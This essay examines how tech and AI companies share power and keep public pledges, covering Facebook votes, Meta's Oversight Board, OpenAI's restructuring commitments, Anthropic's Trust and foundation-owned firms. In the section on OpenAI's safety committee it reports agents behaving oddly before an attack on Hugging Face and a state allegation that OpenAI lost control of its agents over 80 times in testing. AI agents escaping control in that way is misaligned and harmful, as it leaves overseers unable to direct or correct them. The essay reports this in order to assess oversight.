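In December 2022, less than two months after buying Twitter, Elon Musk asked its users, "Should I step down as head of Twitter?" and promised to abide by the result. More than 17.5 million accounts voted in 12 hours, about 26 times as many as in Facebook's last election, and 57.5% voted yes.

Voting took one click and no reading, which probably explains much of the difference. But Twitter had reported about 238 million daily users shortly before Musk bought it, so turnout was still only about 7%, a quarter of Facebook's threshold.

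Nobody could have made Musk honour the result. He said two days later that he would resign as chief executive once he found someone "foolish enough to take the job". Just after a wider group of users had voted against him, he also agreed with a user's suggestion that only paying subscribers should vote in future policy polls.

Linda Yaccarino took over as chief executive in June 2023. Musk had set no deadline, so he arguably kept his promise. The vote led him to give up a title, but he stayed on as executive chairman and chief technology officer and still controlled the company's shares. He also chose his successor and could have dismissed her whenever he liked.

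### Meta's Oversight Board

Zuckerberg tried again in 2018, after a series of scandals, with a plan for an independent body to review Facebook's decisions about what people could post. That body, the Oversight Board, took its first cases in 2020. The public doesn't elect its 21 members. The Board votes on candidates, and the managers of the company that employs its members make the formal appointments. Users can appeal to the Board about a post, and anyone can comment on a case, but the Board chooses which cases to hear.

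Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board in 2019 and later committed another $150 million. It can't take this money back. Under the bylaws published by the Oversight Board (2025), members can lose their seats only for breaking a code of conduct, so Meta can't dismiss someone over an unwelcome ruling. But Meta appoints the trustees and decides whether to put in more money.

Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on a single post within seven days, unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it acts on them only if it decides that it has the technical and operational capacity. The Board can also give advice on policy, which Meta must respond to publicly within 60 days but can reject.

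Meta seems to have kept to these terms. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, states that Meta honoured the Board's rulings and responded to its recommendations as promised. It also states that Meta implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The Board's later *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* gives the same figure for recommendations implemented "in full or in part", which is a weaker claim because a company can adopt only the easy parts of a proposal.

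Some of this advice made a measurable difference. Meta used to remove posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", near the name of anyone on its list of dangerous people. It relaxed the rule after the Board objected, and the Board's data team found that the daily number of posts that used the word and got more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. Meta also began telling users which rule it said they had broken.

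But the Board published only just over 200 decisions in five years, on platforms where people post billions of items a day. It has no say over Meta's largest choices. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech, and the Board did not know this was coming, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*. Dawn (2025) reported that in April the Board said Meta had acted "hastily" and recommended that the company study whether the replacement for fact-checking worked.

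The Board has sometimes avoided power that Meta offered it. In 2021 Meta asked whether it should ban Donald Trump permanently, and the Board sent the decision back on the principle that Meta should apply penalties from its own rules. Still, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law review article, argues that the Board has consistently avoided the hardest questions, which it was created to answer.

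Money may be part of the explanation, since Meta funds the Board only a few years at a time. Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the Board's creation, told Platformer that this "limits their willingness to push back" because the job pays many members very well. Klonick reluctantly gave the Board a C but thought the project was worthwhile, because outside groups previously had to know somebody at Facebook to be heard.

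In April 2026 Meta's commitment to its Oversight Board looked uncertain. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding, was sending it fewer cases, and had told members that funding might stop after 2028. In May the Board's co-chair announced that Meta would provide enough additional money to keep it running through 2028 (Carozza, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). The amount was not public (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*).

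The Board still speaks out. In October the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on protecting elections, prompted partly by Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account. Carozza had told Platformer the previous December that acting like a court and speaking only about cases had constrained the Board. But its future after 2028 depends on Meta, the company it criticises. Meta set the Board up when it feared regulation, and that fear has since faded in the United States. Concessions made under a rare threat are likely to become less secure once the threat fades.

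### What AI companies have asked the public

OpenAI's chief executive once spoke of letting much of the world elect a governance board. The company began with research grants. In May 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI said the experiments would not bind it.

One team, the Meaning Alignment Institute, worked with 500 Americans. A chatbot asked each of them how an AI should respond to a difficult request, such as a girl asking for advice about abortion, and drew out the values behind the answer. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in that situation, and the team combined these judgements into a map linking less wise values to wiser ones. About 89% thought the result was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. OpenAI reported that, across the ten projects, people's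 views often changed and teams struggled to recruit participants who were not comfortable online.

OpenAI then set up a team to work on what it called collective alignment. In 2025 this team asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their rankings with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI's staff drafted possible changes to the Model Spec, adopted some, and put off or rejected others. The participants' rankings therefore led to changes in the rules, but OpenAI decided which changes to make.

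Anthropic ran a more ambitious experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. At the time, Anthropic trained Claude partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the model used to judge its own answers. The two organizations invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a new constitution. Participants could propose statements about how an AI should behave, and vote on other people's, on a website called Polis. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

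Polis sorts people with similar voting records into groups, and the researchers looked for statements that every group liked. A statement's score is roughly the product of each group's agreement rate, so a large group can't simply outvote a small one. With two equal groups, a statement supported by 90% of one and 80% of the other scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A statement supported by 99% of one group and 30% of the other has a majority overall, at 64.5%, but scores only about 0.30.

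The resulting constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own, and put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories. Anthropic didn't release that model, but in 2024 it added a principle on disability rights from the experiment to the constitution for Claude 3.

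The scoring method also removed the most contested questions. Participants disagreed about whether AI should put collective welfare or individual liberty first, so neither position made the list. Leaving out disputed principles is reasonable when deciding how a chatbot should behave, but it wouldn't help with a decision that somebody has to make one way or the other, such as whether to release a risky model.

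Meta has used public discussion rather than voting. Meta's *Governance Innovation* (2025) describes the Community Forums that the company began to pilot in 2022. In a 2023 forum on generative AI, run with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read balanced briefings, talked in small groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. In late 2025 the Stanford lab held a similar forum on AI agents, with about 500 people in the United States and India, for Meta, Microsoft and several other companies, which were free to ignore the results. Participants were more comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks than handling medical or financial matters.

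| Attempt | Who chose the question? | Who could take part? | Did the result bind the company? | Who could end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's votes | Facebook, though comments could force a vote | Active users | Only above 30% turnout | Facebook |
| Musk's poll | Musk | Anyone with a Twitter account | No | Musk |
| Oversight Board | The Board, from appeals and Meta's referrals | 21 members; users can appeal and comment | Yes on single posts, no on policy | Meta, by not renewing the money |
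| Anthropic's public constitution | Anthropic and its partner | About 1,000 Americans | No | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | OpenAI | More than 1,000 people worldwide | No | OpenAI |
| Forums with Stanford | The companies and Stanford | Samples from two to four countries | No | The companies |

The AI experiments were all about how a model should behave or what people would let it do. None covered when the company should hold a model back or who should sit on its board. As far as the public record shows, no leading AI company has promised in advance to obey a public vote on anything.

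### Choosing voters by lottery

Facebook's users had little reason to spend an hour reading two legal documents when each had one vote among hundreds of millions. A citizens' assembly gets around this problem by putting the question to a group small enough, say 150 people, that each member has a good reason to study it. The organizers choose the members by lottery so that the group resembles the population, usually pay them for their time, and have them hear evidence and debate it before they vote.

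A lottery also needs far fewer people. If everyone invited accepts, a random sample of 1,000 will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the whole population's view, and a sample of 150 within about 8. No such margin applies to Facebook's 668,872 participants, because they volunteered. In practice, only a few percent of the people invited to a lottery may accept. Organizers can correct for age, sex and education by holding a second lottery among those who accept, but they can't fully correct for interest in the subject.

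Governments have given citizens' assemblies different amounts of power. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 randomly chosen citizens to review its electoral system, and promised beforehand to put their proposal to a referendum. It held the referendum in 2005, and the proposal won 57.7% of the vote but failed because the government had required 60%. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter". He rejected three of its 149 proposals as soon as it finished in 2020, and his government later weakened others. The members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

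British Columbia's promise was better because it specified the next step, so everyone could see whether the government had taken it. An AI company could promise something similarly narrow, such as keeping a certain kind of product off the market unless an assembly approved it. That veto would give the assembly a decision right, which a purely advisory assembly lacks.

#### Would ordinary people be competent to decide?

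Most members would know little about AI when they started, but Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016 to 2018 suggests that this matters less than one might expect. Its 99 members spent five weekends on abortion law, hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners, and recommended a change that 66% of Irish voters approved the following year. Abortion law is complicated, but the decision depended mainly on values, as do questions like how much risk a company may impose on other people to speed up medical research.

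An assembly is much less suited to judging whether a particular safety test worked or to making urgent decisions. One that meets for five weekends over several months is too slow to review every model release, but it could set the rules for releases in advance and leave experts to apply them.

#### Capture and secrecy

A company that picks the question, the experts and the briefing material can push an assembly towards the answer it wants. Bonneau and colleagues made this complaint about Facebook's ballots, and it applies to every AI experiment in the table. The German-speaking region of Belgium has a partial remedy. Since 2019 a permanent council of 24 citizens has chosen the topics for its assemblies, so politicians can't keep an awkward subject off the agenda. An AI company could likewise let a separate body that it didn't appoint choose the questions.

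In other ways, assembly members are harder to capture than Oversight Board members. Nobody knows who they will be until the lottery, so a company can't court them in advance, and they leave after a short term with no salary to protect. But because their terms are short, the permanent staff and experts, who stay on and learn how the company works, may end up guiding each new group of members.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A developer can't safely tell 150 strangers how to get past a model's safeguards, and it won't want rivals to learn its plans. Courts manage a version of it. The jurors in *Musk v. Altman* saw private texts between Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, and jurors in other cases hear confidential evidence under a judge's orders. For the most dangerous details, an assembly would probably have to rely on a summary by independent experts, which would give those experts much of the power.

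#### Which public?

Facebook let only its own users vote, although its policies also affected people who had never joined. Anthropic asked only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. An assembly of 1,000 that matched the world's population would have about 40 Americans and 350 members from China and India combined. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their products in China, and Chinese members might not feel free to disagree with their government in front of others.

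A company might reasonably start with one country, because a national assembly is easier to organise and can answer to a court that already has power over the company. If it starts with the United States, it should say that it has given a vote to Americans rather than to "humanity".

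## Checking deadlines and conduct after the pledge

No leading AI company has promised to obey a public vote, but OpenAI and Anthropic have made narrower promises with deadlines, and some of those deadlines have passed. How a company handled its past promises is some of the best evidence outsiders can get about whether it will keep new ones. On the day he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked people to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

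### Keeping a record

A useful record has one line for each promise, with the date, the exact words, the deadline, the result and a saved copy of the source page, because companies edit their websites. Whoever keeps the record should write down what would count as keeping the promise before the deadline, because someone who decides this afterwards will tend to find what they expected.

For example, one term of OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general gave it a year to have a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. These are possible rules for that term.

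| Mark | What would earn it |
|---|---|
| Kept | Two directors sit only on the Foundation's board by 28 October 2026 |
| Late | The same, after that date |
| Diluted | The second director also gets a vote on the company's board, or the state agrees to a weaker term |
| Broken | OpenAI refuses, or another six months pass with no appointment |
| Unknown | Outsiders can't tell |

Many promises about how a company runs itself will be marked "unknown". Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance because companies don't have to disclose much about it.

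The record should also show where the evidence came from. A company's blog post may be accurate, but the company chose what to put in it. Sworn testimony is better, since lying under oath is a crime and the other side's lawyers can question the witness. Evidence that anyone can check, such as a list of directors, is best.

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain, the coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, published five indicators to watch over the following year. This is a good example to follow because the coalition published them before it could know how OpenAI would do on them.

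### OpenAI's first year under the restructuring agreements

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain gave separate verdicts on 20 of the commitments OpenAI had made to the attorneys general.

| Verdict | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain | 1 |
| To be determined | 2 |

"Presumed compliant" means roughly that the coalition saw no sign of a breach but had no proof that OpenAI had complied. For example, OpenAI's leaders must meet regularly with the attorneys general's staff, but nothing about those meetings is public. OpenAI had kept 13 of its 20 commitments (65%) if the presumed cases count as kept, but 5 (25%) if only the proven ones count.

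#### The second Foundation-only director

OpenAI appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. It kept this promise under the rules above, as anyone can confirm from the two boards' member lists.

Paragraph 14 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) says that "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, will serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, this seems to require someone already on both boards to give up the company seat. OpenAI appointed a new person instead, so nobody had to leave the company's board. This leaves a small doubt about whether OpenAI met the term, but it makes little difference to the numbers. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors now sit on both boards, compared with eight of ten under the strict reading. The campaigners who follow the agreements most closely have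 accepted the appointment as meeting the term.

Two other appointments did more to limit the effect of Christiano's arrival. In July OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Not For Private Gain noted that both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Christiano's arrival made the Foundation-only directors two of 11, but they would have been two of nine without Vélez and Vince.

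#### The first annual report

OpenAI's company must publish "fully public reports at least annually" on its progress toward the mission. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the natural deadline for the first report was a year later. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain checked in September. The memorandum doesn't specify when the first year starts, so OpenAI could argue that the deadline is the end of 2026, but a report published after October should count as late.

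It is harder to say what the report has to contain. A brochure about medical grants would arguably meet the term, because curing diseases benefits humanity. Not For Private Gain expects the report to feature the Foundation's giving prominently and has listed eight topics it wants covered, including how and when the Safety and Security Committee used its powers and whether OpenAI still stands by its promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI. An outsider could fairly mark the report as diluted if it never mentions the committee, because the committee is the Foundation's main means of supervising safety.

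#### The committee's staff and the two delays

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified that it had formally asked to delay a model twice, and that "many other times" its requests for information before a final review had ended up delaying a release. This is good evidence because he gave it under oath.

Kolter's account doesn't show how well the committee uses its power. He didn't say which models it delayed, for how long, or why, so a delay could have been anything from a one-day wait for a missing test result to three months of extra work. The lack of resistance he described could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for things management was willing to give.

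The record looks worst on staffing. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive in September. The hires that Not For Private Gain could find worked on grants and general operations, and none supported the committee. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, seemed to approve of this division of labour. He testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

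That makes some sense, because the company employs the people who understand the models. But the committee exists to check those people's work, and if it has no staff of its own, it has to rely on the company for nearly everything it knows. Christiano's place on the committee helps, since he can judge technical evidence himself, but he is only one part-time member.

#### What the committee knew in July 2026

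When it disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on the new security controls and that the committee was overseeing the review. Both statements describe the committee's role after the attack. Staff had noticed odd behavior by the agents as early as May, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether anyone had told the committee. TechCrunch reported in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI hadn't answered a question about his view of the company's safety practices.

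The California Attorney General has since said, in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the committee heard about only a few of those cases, it lacked the information it needed to do its job. If it heard about most of them, the public should know why it let the tests go on, or what it asked for instead. The state is suing the Foundation as well as the company, so the case may reveal what the committee knew and how it responded.

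The committee's members might not have known about the early warnings even if OpenAI kept to the agreement. Paragraph 10 of the memorandum entitles the chair, Kolter, to the safety information that the company's board receives. If management told neither board about the warnings, that paragraph gave Kolter no right to hear about them.

#### An update that came due with the model

Some promises are tied to an event rather than a date. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would review the policy at least once a year and update it before any model reached a "critical" level of ability. By September 2026, the framework was 17 months old and still didn't mention that OpenAI now consisted of a foundation and a company. OpenAI may have reviewed the framework and left it unchanged, so it is unknown whether the annual review happened.

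The other promise is easier to judge. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI designated its Astra model as having critical abilities in cyberattacks before writing the safeguards for such models into the framework, so the update was late. On 18 August OpenAI had announced that it would revise the framework and slow its training in the meantime. That is a reasonable way to handle a missed deadline, but the promise was meant to have the rules ready before they were needed.

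#### Access for outside assessors

OpenAI did better on a newer promise. On 12 September Altman committed the company to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. A month later Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, wrote that it might use their firing as a reason to end its work with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or to give outside auditors much less access. The three had worked closely with such groups. On 16 November OpenAI named METR as one of its first four assessors, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. ABC News published *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) the same day.

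"Kept so far" is a fair rating, with a note that the evidence comes from OpenAI. Reports from the assessors themselves would support the rating better, particularly if one of them published something OpenAI would have preferred to leave out.

### When Anthropic's Trust could appoint directors, and when it did

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. It said the Trust would gain board seats in stages, based on time and how much money the company had raised, and would elect a majority of the board within four years. The charter in force in 2024 set exact dates, giving the Trust a second seat from July of that year and a third from November, on what was then a board of five. The board later grew to seven, and the Trust's share rose to four seats.

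| Trust seat | When the Trust could fill it | Who first filled it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Before July 2024 | Jay Kreps, May 2024 | Short |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, May 2025 | 10 months |
| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell, February 2026 | 15 months |
| Fourth | February 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, April 2026 | 2 months |

Anthropic met its public four-year deadline at least a year early, when the Trust's directors became a majority of the board in April 2026. But the charter's schedule would have allowed that majority 17 months sooner. During those months, Anthropic could correctly say that the Trust had the right to elect most of the board, even though directors chosen by the Trust held at most half the seats.

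Anthropic can fairly answer that it handed over the power on schedule and that the trustees decided how fast to use it. Finding a director who understands AI and has no conflict of interest takes time, and a hasty choice might have been worse than an empty seat. But outsiders who want to know who can stop a founder should look at who holds the board seats. The majority lasted only about a month, until Kreps resigned.

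The Trust was also short of trustees. Its fourth, Christopher Stubbs, joined on 21 October 2026, five days before Anthropic published its draft prospectus, and the fifth seat was still empty. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the stock market listing to put growing pressure on the arrangement.

That prospectus introduced the founders' new voting share. The share broke no promise in the 2023 announcement, which covered the Trust's seats but not the founders' votes. However, the Trust now needs outside approval for one of its four seats. A supporter can say that the Trust still picks all four names, but an outsider who wrote down in 2023 that "elect a majority" meant electing one without anyone's permission should now mark the promise as diluted, about seven months after the Trust first had its majority.

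### OpenAI's 20% for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power AI researchers need to run experiments.

The promise had a number and an end date, which made it far more precise than most of what AI companies say about safety. But OpenAI didn't say how much compute it had secured, or whether the team would get its share evenly over the four years or mostly at the end.

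OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and the company moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Citing about half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter, *Fortune* reported that month that OpenAI had never given the team the promised amount and had repeatedly turned down its requests. In the *New Yorker*'s 2026 investigation of Altman, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. OpenAI disputed this.

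By August 2024, the promise had changed. After a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour it, Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as the commitment OpenAI had made the year before.

To compare the two versions with invented figures, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and another 900 by July 2027. Under the first version, it owed 20 units to research on controlling superintelligence. Under the second, it owes at least 200 units, ten times as much, to "safety efforts", but the company decides what qualifies. It could count filters that stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice, or the testing it has to do before any release. These are worthwhile, but a company would spend heavily on them even without a promise.

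The pledge should be rated "diluted", because OpenAI closed the team and widened the purpose. The four-year period ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still provide the original amount of compute. No one can confirm this unless OpenAI publishes how it divides its compute or lets an outside auditor see the figures. Until then, the evidence is the company's denial against Leike's public complaint and the accounts of unnamed people who were there. The complaint and those accounts seem more convincing than the denial, since several people gave similar accounts two years apart and OpenAI could have answered them with a single number.

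### Studies that score many promises

A few researchers have scored large groups of promises with one method. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) broke down the eight commitments that 16 companies had made to President Biden's administration, starting in July 2023, into specific actions. They gave each company points for what it had publicly shown it was doing. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

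The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief copy a whole system. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The scores could reflect only what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security would still get zero if it published nothing about it. Wang and colleagues sensibly concluded that companies should publish evidence of how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can check.

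OpenAI's first place is also limited evidence about who controls the company. The White House commitments covered matters such as security testing, watermarks and research on social risks. None of them gave anyone outside a company a say in its decisions, so a company could score 100% and still have a founder whom nobody could overrule.

A second group of promises dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish a policy on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in its December 2025 update, counted 12 of the 20 companies with such a policy. Elon Musk's xAI released a draft in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months, but it missed that date and published the policy in August.

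*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 published policies on 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The policies scored between 8% and 35%. A policy that matched the best existing one on every criterion would have scored 52%. The scores measure only what the policies contain, so a company might do better than its policy or ignore it.

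The two kinds of score measure whether a company published and the quality of what it published. All 12 companies kept the Seoul promise to publish, though not all on time, but none scores much more than a third for quality. Averages can also mislead, because a company that keeps nine trivial promises and breaks the one that mattered has a record of 90%. It helps to check the promise one cares about before looking at a total.

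*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026), published by the AI Now Institute, compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether their different legal structures had changed what they did. It found that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". That is too strong as a universal rule, because OpenAI stopped training its strongest models for a time in September 2026 and Anthropic put off a training run by at least six weeks, and both presumably lost money by it. The finding is more plausible as a general tendency. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and a company that keeps needing investors' money has a strong reason to please them, whatever its charter.

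### How companies change a promise after making it

The 20% promise shows how much a company can alter by rewording. Saved copies help outsiders notice changes, as in a smaller case at Anthropic. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. Anthropic then said it still stood by them and would add a section showing where its work matched them. It may have just been tidying up, but without the watchdog's comparison, few people would have known to ask about the removal.

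It can be hard to tell whether a company has reworded its mission. Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed all the safety language from its mission statement when it restructured, but Not For Private Gain listed as met the commitment to keep the mission unchanged. They were probably looking at different documents. OpenAI's earlier tax filings described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", and it has since dropped the word "safely". But the shorter sentence it uses now, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, has been in its Charter since 2018. Showing that a company changed its wording requires comparing two versions of the same document.

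Anthropic made a much larger change publicly. In February 2026, it dropped a promise it had made in 2023 not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. His argument deserves to be taken seriously, and announcing a change gives people the chance to object. But the record should still show that Anthropic withdrew the promise when keeping it had started to look like a competitive disadvantage.

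A company can also leave a promise's wording unchanged and argue that it isn't due yet. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. It explained the delay by calling the release "experimental". Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, including by outside testers. Both sides could cite the text of the commitments, which promised openness but set no deadline for it after a release.

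### Scorecards written by campaigners

Much of the detailed checking of OpenAI comes from people who oppose it. Reading 28 paragraphs of a legal agreement and following up each one takes weeks, and a neutral party has little reason to do it. So an outsider should use a campaigner's facts but judge for themselves whether OpenAI met each commitment.

*OpenAI Report Card*, published in late October 2026 for the anniversary of the agreements, describes Christiano's appointment as coming "at the last minute", although he joined weeks before the deadline. It also states as a fact that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, just before the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, had reported in August that this was in dispute. The *Financial Times* had written that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI said the team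 still existed. The card may turn out to be right about the team, but a reader who saw only the card wouldn't know there was a disagreement.

Not For Private Gain's table is more careful and gives OpenAI credit that a hostile writer might have left out, but some of its verdicts are judgements that others could make differently. It marked OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" on the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions, citing the Hugging Face attack. "Unknown" would have been a better mark, because a bad outcome can follow from an honest mistake, and nobody outside the boardroom knows what the directors considered or whether the question reached them. OpenAI could change the mark by publishing the minutes of one committee meeting, with the dangerous technical details removed.

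## Drafting a commitment that outsiders would have reason to believe

A founder who sincerely wants to share power has to write a promise that will still hold if the founder changes their mind or the company gets a new chief executive or owner. A few founders outside AI have tried this, with very different results.

### Two founders who gave their companies away

The physicist Ernst Abbe was a partner in Carl Zeiss's optics company in Jena, Germany, and had helped Otto Schott start a glassworks there. In 1889, the year after Zeiss died, Abbe set up a foundation, the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung. Two years later, according to a history by the foundation, he transferred to it his shares in both companies and those of Zeiss's son Roderich. The foundation has owned all of Zeiss since then, and all of Schott since 1919. Abbe stayed on as a manager until 1903, but he could no longer sell the companies or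 leave them to his heirs.

The current statute (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2024) puts the science ministers of the German states of Baden-Württemberg and Thuringia in charge. They appoint a three-member council, which votes the foundation's shares, and they can dismiss its members early only for an important reason. A science association and the chambers of commerce each propose one member.

The foundation may not sell its shares in either company or let anyone else buy in, except in cases the statute lists, such as its own dissolution. The ministers can amend a term, including this ban, only if changed conditions have made it impossible, unworkable or plainly contrary to what Abbe intended. They must also give written reasons, get approval from the state authority that supervises foundations, and announce the change to the companies' employees. Any employee can then sue within 12 months to have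 the amendment set aside, and this right to sue is one of a few terms that nobody may alter.

Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, kept much more control. In September 2022 his family gave 98% of the shares, all non-voting and worth about $3 billion, to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the dividends on protecting the environment. The other 2%, with all the votes, went to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. Fortune (2022) reported that family members and their closest advisers would oversee the trust, which approves board appointments and charter changes. The family also stayed on the board and guides Holdfast's giving, according to texfash's *Patagonia Founder Yvon Chouinard Gives Company Away, Says Earth Is Only Shareholder*. A more sceptical article in Fortune (2022) concluded that the family was giving away profits and keeping control.

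Chouinard's gift was still a sacrifice, because the family can't take the money back. It also stops a future heir from selling Patagonia to the highest bidder. But the family holds nearly the same decision rights as before, and the gift mostly protects Patagonia's mission from outsiders. Abbe's transfer, by contrast, put people he would never meet in charge of the company.

### How foundation-owned companies perform

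Foundations control many of Denmark's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has tested for about 30 years whether such companies do badly. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Thomsen and Rose compared companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that the foundation-owned ones performed no worse than the others, although economists might expect them to do badly because nobody in charge gets rich by running them well.

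Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn studied a larger set of Danish companies in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) and found that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Advocates often quote a finding from this line of research that about 60% of foundation-owned companies reach the age of 40, compared with 10% of others.

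That gap probably exaggerates the effect of foundation ownership, because founders tend to give foundations companies that have already succeeded. Suppose that of every 100 ordinary companies, 30 reach the age of 20 and 10 reach 40, so a third of those that reach 20 also reach 40. If foundations took over only companies that were already 20 years old, the fair comparison would be between the 60% and 33%.

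Danish foundations also have their own law and a public supervisor, which foundations elsewhere may lack. Like the studies of share classes, this research doesn't measure whether companies kept their promises to the public. It does weaken the claim that a company needs a controlling founder or profit-seeking owners to compete.

A foundation with voting control can also use it to remove a company's directors. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has about 77% of the votes at Novo Nordisk, forced out the company's chair and six other directors after a disagreement about the board. The foundation's chair then became chair of the company as well.

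### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a contract

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield sold their ice cream company, Ben & Jerry's, to Unilever in 2000. Unilever got the shares but agreed to leave part of the control with an independent board. Cohen (2022) later filed the merger agreement in court.

Under the agreement, seven of the board's 11 members were independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever could remove one of them only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and could block new products, marketing and uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, chose the chief executive after consulting the board, and had the last word on the annual business plan.

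Unilever lawyer Ronald Soiefer said of the deal, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The former directors and the brand's charity quote him in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026). They say the board used its powers for two decades to keep a Vermont factory open and resist cheaper ingredients.

The relationship broke down after Ben & Jerry's decided in 2021 to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever sold the brand's rights there without the board's consent, the directors sued, and the two sides settled in December 2022. The directors sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements about Gaza and Donald Trump. Unilever denied censoring the company.

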